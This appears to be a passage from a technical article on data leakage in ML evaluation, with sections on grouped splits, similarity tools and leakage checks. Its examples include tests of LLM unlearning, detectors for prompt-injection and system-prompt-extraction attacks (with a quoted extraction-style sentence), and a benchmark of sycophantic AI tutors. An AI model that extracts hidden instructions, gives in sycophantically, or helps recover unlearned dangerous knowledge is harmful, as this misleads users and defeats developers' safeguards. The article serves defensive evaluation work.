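Later studies vary the text used for retraining. *BLUR* (2025) found that answers came closer to the originals when this text was more closely related to the removed subject. Related text may either revive hidden knowledge or teach it again. But even text with little relevance brought back some of the answers, and relearning is less likely to explain that.

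*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that small networks trained on logical clauses recovered knowledge of an erased clause after training on unrelated clauses. The weights consistently moved back along the path they had taken during erasure, which random drift would not explain.

Leakage can also make unlearning look too successful if the test repeats the sentences used for unlearning. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with models that had never learned the facts. Many methods looked adequate on the phrasings used in unlearning, but when tested on new paraphrases, the models that had looked adequate still favoured the removed facts by an average of 2.82 nats, or about 17 times the probability. Deeb and Roger reduced this problem by using plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions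 for the test.

Failure to recover a fact by prompting is also weak evidence that a model has lost it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), neither reworded questions nor five examples from the removed data restored a model's knowledge, but the paper classifies the forgetting as reversible through further training.

The most direct comparison is between the unlearned model and one trained from the start without the data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for using the second model as the standard, and for comparing internal representations as well as outputs. This would also solve the boiling point problem. If the model trained without the data can give the boiling point in kelvin after learning it in Celsius, then the same recovery in the unlearned model is not evidence of what unlearning left behind. But training a second large language model from scratch is usually too expensive.

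Independent facts are the right way to test what remains in the weights, but a user may be able to deduce a dangerous fact that isn't stored there. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore includes deduction in its test. For each fact to be removed, the test collects the chains of other facts from which the model could reconstruct it. A chain counts as broken if the model gets at least one of its facts wrong or has no confidence in it. The test also samples 30 nearby facts outside these chains to check that the unlearning method has not destroyed unrelated knowledge.

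### How the errors affect safety decisions

A developer who expects nearly perfect detection because of an inflated score might remove other protections, such as human approval before an AI agent acts on incoming emails. With whole datasets held out, Fomin's classifier caught 66.7% of the attacks hidden in outside text and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 contained such an attack, 100,000 prompts would produce about 67 correct alarms and 6,800 false ones, and 33 attacks would get through. But discarding a classifier because it scores lower on held-out datasets could also be a mistake, since Akhi's classifier caught every attack of a familiar type, even in new wording.

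Developers may deploy a probe with an inflated score as a monitor that detects little. A below-chance score can lead them to discard a useful probe, or to conclude that a model is concealing something. Reversing the probe's answers is risky. It would seem to raise the accuracy of the probe that scored 0.244 to 0.756, but the unreversed probe is right about 56% of the time on new pairs, so the reversed one would be right only about 44% of the time.

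A developer may abandon an unlearning method that works if the test is built on facts that imply each other. The developer may release a model that still contains dangerous knowledge if the test repeats the sentences used for unlearning or uses only invented facts from a final round of training. If the developer controls access to the model, it can add other safeguards after discovering the mistake. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them, and anyone can retrain the model to recover the knowledge.

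## How to build a split that leakage cannot cross

A grouped split puts each cluster of related items entirely in training or entirely in test, so no listed relation can connect a test item to a training item. It protects only against relations the experimenter has listed and can detect.

### The procedure on twelve questions

1. State the claim that the score should support.
2. List the transformations that preserve the label or change it in a known way, and decide which of them count as leaks under that claim.
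3. Link every two items that a listed transformation connects, and every two that are nearly identical.
4. Put two items in the same cluster if any chain of links joins them.
5. Assign each whole cluster to training or test.
6. Augment the training items only after this assignment.

*Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for near-identical items. It links two items *x* and *x′* when their distance *f*(*x*, *x′*) is below a chosen threshold *τ*. If each cluster of linked items stays on one side of the split, every test item is at least *τ* away from every training item.

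Suppose a developer has collected twelve questions about addition modulo 5. The developer claims that a model can answer sums it hasn't seen in either order, so putting a sum in one split and its reversed version in the other counts as a leak. One of the questions, "2+4=", is a near-duplicate of "2+4".

| Cluster | Links | Side |
|---|---|---|
| **2+4, 4+2, 2+4=** | Swap and near-duplicate | Training |
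| **1+3, 3+1** | Swap | Training |
| **1+1** | None | Training |
| **0+4** | None | Training |
| **1+2** | None | Training |
| **0+3, 3+0** | Swap | Test |
| **2+2** | None | Test |
| **3+4** | None | Test |

"4+2" and "2+4=" end up in the same cluster because each is linked to "2+4", even though neither the swap nor the near-duplicate check links them directly. The fourth step follows chains of links to catch such pairs. If the developer instead drew four test questions at random, an average of 1.9 of them would leak, and about one draw in 16 would keep every cluster whole.

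Some assignments keep the clusters whole but still make a poor test. Holding out 1+3, 3+1, 1+1 and 1+2 would remove the number 1 from training, and a model cannot be expected to add a number it has never seen. The developer should check that the training set still contains every symbol and answer that the claim depends on the model having seen. The split in the table passes this check. Augmentation then adds two new training questions, 4+0 and 2+1, neither of which is a version of a test question.

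### Tools for finding related items

A canonical form is the best tool for an exact symmetry. Writing the smaller number first turns both 2+4 and 4+2 into 2+4, so a program can group a million sums in one pass without comparing them in pairs. But a canonical form covers only the symmetries built into it, and two items that differ in any other way, however slightly, will not match. Larson and Leach use a fingerprint of an image's decoded pixels, which is the same however the file is compressed. When AndroDex, a collection of Android programs drawn as images, is split at random, 44.3% of the test images have a copy or near-copy in training. Exact matching finds only the 32.3% that are identical pixel for pixel.

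MinHash finds texts that share much of their wording. It treats each text as a set of short runs of characters and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets *A* and *B*:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

To do this, a program gives every possible run a random number and records the smallest number in each text. The smallest number across two texts is equally likely to belong to any of their runs. The recorded numbers match if and only if both texts contain that run, so the chance of a match is exactly J. The program repeats this with many random numberings to build a short signature for each text, then compares only texts whose signatures partly agree.

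If MinHash compares runs of two characters, "2+4" and "2+4=" have a similarity of 2/3, so it can find the near-duplicate. But "2+4" and "4+2" share no runs and score 0, while "2+4" and "3+4" score 1/3 even though their answers differ. MinHash therefore can't replace the canonical form. It also misses paraphrases, translations and changes of encoding, a limitation that *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) acknowledges for its own test of a detector for attacks on language models.

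A developer can find items with the same meaning by combining an embedding model with a language model as judge, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for Olmo 3's training data, but both steps produce errors.

Any similarity threshold needs checking against something other than the similarity measure. Larson and Leach counted the pairs within their threshold whose labels disagreed. On five of seven benchmarks, labels disagreed in at most 0.15% of these pairs, compared with 50% to 99% of random pairs. That check misses false matches between programs with the same label, so for one collection they also compared the original program files. The median file distance was 4 or less for matched images and 280 for other pairs from the same malware family, which is strong evidence that the matches were real.

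### How chained links merge a dataset

Even a low rate of false links can ruin a grouped split. Suppose a judge compares every pair among 10,000 unrelated items and wrongly links one pair in 5,000. This produces about 10,000 false links, or two per item on average. If the links fall at random, about 80% of the items end up in a single cluster.

Correct links can have the same effect. In *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, Zheng and Xu (2026) linked passages by near-identical wording and by membership in the same document. In Doc2Dial, which has 31,602 passages from 488 government-service documents, the largest cluster held 1.31% of the passages when they were linked by wording alone, 1.56% by document alone, and 98.80% by both. A single repeated sentence joins all the passages of two documents, so 487 well-placed repetitions would join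 all 488.

In MyFixit, a collection of repair guides, the largest cluster held under 0.2% of the collection when only one kind of link was used and 41.64% when both were. The other four collections did not merge into one large cluster, and their largest clusters held between 1.5% and 13.8%. The audit could not establish whether this merging depends on repetition between documents or whether any large number of links would cause it.

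The number of clusters can hide this problem, so Zheng and Xu also report an effective number. If cluster *j* holds a share *p*ⱼ of the items:

effective number = 1 / Σ *p*ⱼ²

The twelve questions above form eight clusters, with an effective number of 6.5. MyFixit has 5,375 clusters but an effective number of only 5.8, because one cluster dominates.

A rule that works for a small dataset can also fail as the dataset grows, because each new item may bridge two clusters. Oga, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Mass*, examined a rule from research on identifying molecules from their mass spectra. The rule links two molecules when turning one into the other would change fewer than about ten chemical bonds. Researchers chose it for a set of 29,000 molecules. Among the 227,690 now in public libraries, one cluster holds 95.5%, so a test set drawn from the remaining clusters can contain at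 most 4.5% of the molecules.

One way to break up such a cluster is to require greater similarity for a link, which gives smaller clusters but lets closer relatives cross the split. Another is to stop following chains of links. Lobandi and colleagues did this after their first method merged 76,558 product photographs with white backgrounds into one group. Their new method makes one image the centre of a group and adds every ungrouped image whose 64-bit fingerprint differs from the centre's in at most six bits. The largest group then had 943 images. But two images near the edges of different groups can still resemble each other closely and land on opposite sides of the split.

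Lavertu and colleagues avoid that drawback by dividing a large cluster into densely linked communities, assigning whole communities to training or test, and then deleting every training item that still has a link to a test item. This works best when the communities have few links between them, because otherwise it deletes much of the training set.

If each item in a chain is only nearly identical to the next, the two ends may have nothing in common, so the developer can safely break the chain by removing direct neighbours. The developer has to keep the whole orbit together when the relation is an exact symmetry, because an item at the far end of the chain then reveals the answer as surely as a neighbour does.

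### Four designs from 2026

Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, trained classifiers to recognize harmful replies from language models. They sent their questions to 16 models using several attack techniques, which produced 563,216 replies to 9,968 questions, or about 57 per question. With a random split, nearly every question in the test set would also have had replies in the training set. A classifier could then have learned which questions usually get harmful replies, though this wouldn't determine the label, because one model may refuse a request that another fulfils. The team kept all replies to a question on the same side of the split and kept the share of harmful replies similar across parts. They grouped replies only by identical question text, so two wordings of one question could still end up on different sides. For the final comparison, they used two benchmarks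 kept entirely out of training.

Leakage can also affect a benchmark that nobody trains on. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tests whether a language model acting as a tutor gives in when a student insists on a mistake. The benchmark has 360 misconceptions, each in nine variants that combine three levels of student confidence with three kinds of pressure. Kasneci and Kasneci used 108 misconceptions to refine their scoring rules and kept the other 252 for the test. If they had instead refined the rules on a random 30% of the 3,240 variants, about 94% of the test variants would have shared a misconception with at least one variant used to refine the rules.

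Grouping doesn't make the test variants independent. The error bars for each kind of pressure treat about 756 replies per tutor as independent, although they come from 252 misconceptions, each presented at three confidence levels. If a tutor responds to each misconception the same way at all three levels, the error bars should be about 1.7 times as wide.

Goehausen and Sousa give prompts the same group key if they are pieces of the same longer prompt or if MinHash finds a similarity of about 0.8 or more. They then run the same detector with a random split and a grouped split, and use the difference in F1 score to estimate leakage. An earlier version of the test did not balance the labels between groups, so the difference also reflected unequal shares of attacks. In the published evaluation, every prompt fits in one piece, so only MinHash similarity links prompts. The headline scores still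 come from the random split.

The remaining design is for items that are related in two ways. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors for prompts that try to make a language model reveal confidential text, such as the developer's hidden instructions. Each attack item pairs a confidential text with an attack template. Linking all items that share a text or a template would put nearly all of them in one group, as it did in Doc2Dial. The team instead reserved 30% of the texts and 30% of the templates, and used four separate tests. The table gives the AUROC of two detectors for Llama-3.1-8B. One uses the probabilities the model assigns to the last 20 tokens of the input. The other adds the sentence "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" and uses the probabilities of those words.

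| Test items | Last 20 tokens | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar texts, familiar attacks** | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| **New texts, familiar attacks** | 0.961 | 0.980 |
| **Familiar texts, new attacks** | 0.611 | 0.977 |
| **New texts, new attacks** | 0.624 | 0.975 |

Holding out only the confidential texts would have made the two detectors look almost equally good. The separate tests show that the first detector depends on the wording of the attack. A single test with both new texts and new attack wording could not have revealed this.

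### Checks for an existing result

Many results come from random splits that nobody will rebuild, but several checks can show how far to trust them. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) gives examples of such checks, using 1.26 million purchase records from two US states. The task is to assign a product code to a short description such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT". Organizations buy the same things repeatedly, so under a random split about 61% of the test descriptions also occur in training.

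The first step is to run a program that looks up the most similar training item and applies any known symmetry, as the inverse model does for knowledge graphs. On the Washington records, a lookup program scored 87.5% under the random split, about the same as a trained transformer (87.1%). When Gupta kept identical descriptions together, the lookup program fell to 79.5% and the transformer to 83.0%, showing an advantage for the transformer that the random split had hidden.

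The next step is to score the leaked and clean items separately. On the California records, the best simple classifier got 56.0% of the repeated descriptions right, 31.9% of the new ones, and 45.9% overall. The estimated inflation is 14 points if the overall score is compared with the score on new descriptions, but only 5.1 points if it is compared with the 40.8% the classifier scored under the grouped split. Gupta explains that grouping also makes the training set more varied, which helps the classifier. The clean items under a random split are probably harder as well. A description that occurs 50 times will almost certainly have a copy in training, so the clean items are mostly rare purchases, whereas a grouped split can hold out common ones too.

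The developer can also vary the share of test items that have a partner in the training set, as Tian and colleagues did for the addition table. It is best to keep the test set fixed and replace each removed partner with an unrelated item, so that the training set stays the same size. If the score falls steadily as partners are removed, the leak was inflating it. A sudden collapse is harder to interpret, because the removed partners may have carried information the model needed to learn the rule.

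A control benchmark can show whether an improvement is specific to the test. The control should require the same skill, have no related examples in the training data, and be easy enough for an improvement to show.

Developers can also check for leakage with random labels, if they assign them correctly. Scoring a model's existing predictions against shuffled labels cannot detect leakage, because any fixed set of predictions would score at chance. Goehausen and Sousa ran this test on their detector and took the chance result as evidence against leakage. A developer can learn more by giving each cluster a single random label, keeping the original random split and retraining the model. The model then has no rule to learn, so any test accuracy above chance comes from related training items. The swapper's score on the mirrored table of random digits is an example.

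### Why a lower score is not always a truer one

Lavertu and colleagues found that their split gave lower scores than a random split for predicting how well short proteins kill bacteria. They describe these scores as more realistic, which is plausible because related proteins often have similar effects. But a strict split can also lower scores for reasons other than removing leakage.

A grouped split can lower the test score by removing information from training, which is probably why Tian and colleagues' network stopped generalizing when swapped pairs stayed on the same side of the split. A low score may mean that the training data were inadequate, not that the model can learn only shortcuts. Increasing the training share while keeping the clusters whole helps distinguish these two explanations.

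A strict split can also change what the test contains. In the molecule libraries, a held-out molecule is heavier than a training molecule 88.1% of the time. Oga and colleagues explain that ten changed bonds are a larger share of a small molecule than of a large one. Small molecules therefore join the giant cluster more easily, and the test set consists largely of big ones. A model may do badly on this test because the molecules are large rather than because their structures are unfamiliar. Holding out whole datasets of prompts similarly mixes new sources with new kinds of attack.

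Grouping can even shift the mix of labels. At one level of detail in the California purchase records, a program that always gives the most common product code scored 4.9% under the random split and 7.0% under the grouped one. The program ignores the descriptions, so leakage can't explain the change. Developers can look for such shifts by training a classifier to tell training items from test items. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference. This check can't detect leakage, because a random split usually passes it however much it leaks.

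Replacing the test items' relatives in the training set with unrelated items, as described above, shows how much of the drop in score on the stricter split is due to leakage. If the replacement hardly changes the score, the drop has some other cause.

Some relations, such as the reflection in subtraction, are easy to leave off the list. Lobandi and colleagues had already separated near-duplicate photographs, but accuracy fell by another 0.7 points when they removed training images from the same web pages as test images. One way to look for unknown relations is to plot accuracy against each test item's similarity to its nearest training item. If accuracy rises with similarity among supposedly clean items, an unlisted relation may be raising it, although the most similar items may also be more typical and therefore easier. Collecting test data from a new source or a later period makes the split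 depend less on a complete list.

### When a random split is the right choice

The California purchase records show how the right split depends on the claim. The table gives the accuracy of the best simple classifier under four splits.

| What will be new in use | Split | Descriptions already in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing but the particular records** | Random | 61% | 45.9% |
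| **The item descriptions** | By description | 0% | 40.8% |
| **The year** | By date | 52% | 41.0% |
| **The suppliers** | By supplier | about 45% | 33.7% |

A random split is right when the items to be classified will come from the same source with the same mix of repeats. For example, an organization may have people assign product codes to a random sample of old purchases, then use a classifier to code the rest. The rest will include repeats of purchases in the sample, so a test without repeats would underestimate the classifier's accuracy. For next year's purchases, a split by date is better, because it keeps only the repeats that recur over time.

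A random split is also reasonable when the items are independent, or when knowing one item helps little in predicting the labels of related items, as with the satellite images of construction sites. It is useful alongside a grouped split too, because both scores are needed to measure how much the relations between items matter.

An organization may need both kinds of score for the same system. Gupta's company sells a product that first searches for an earlier purchase with a known code and uses the classifier only when it finds none. Reusing an old code is legitimate here, but it means the classifier receives only unfamiliar items. In one month, reviewers at three organizations accepted 32.4% of 1,084 suggestions for such items, close to the 31.9% accuracy on new descriptions and far below the random-split score of 45.9%. The match may be partly luck, because acceptance rates differed by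 about nine points across the three organizations, and their product categories were different from those in the public data.
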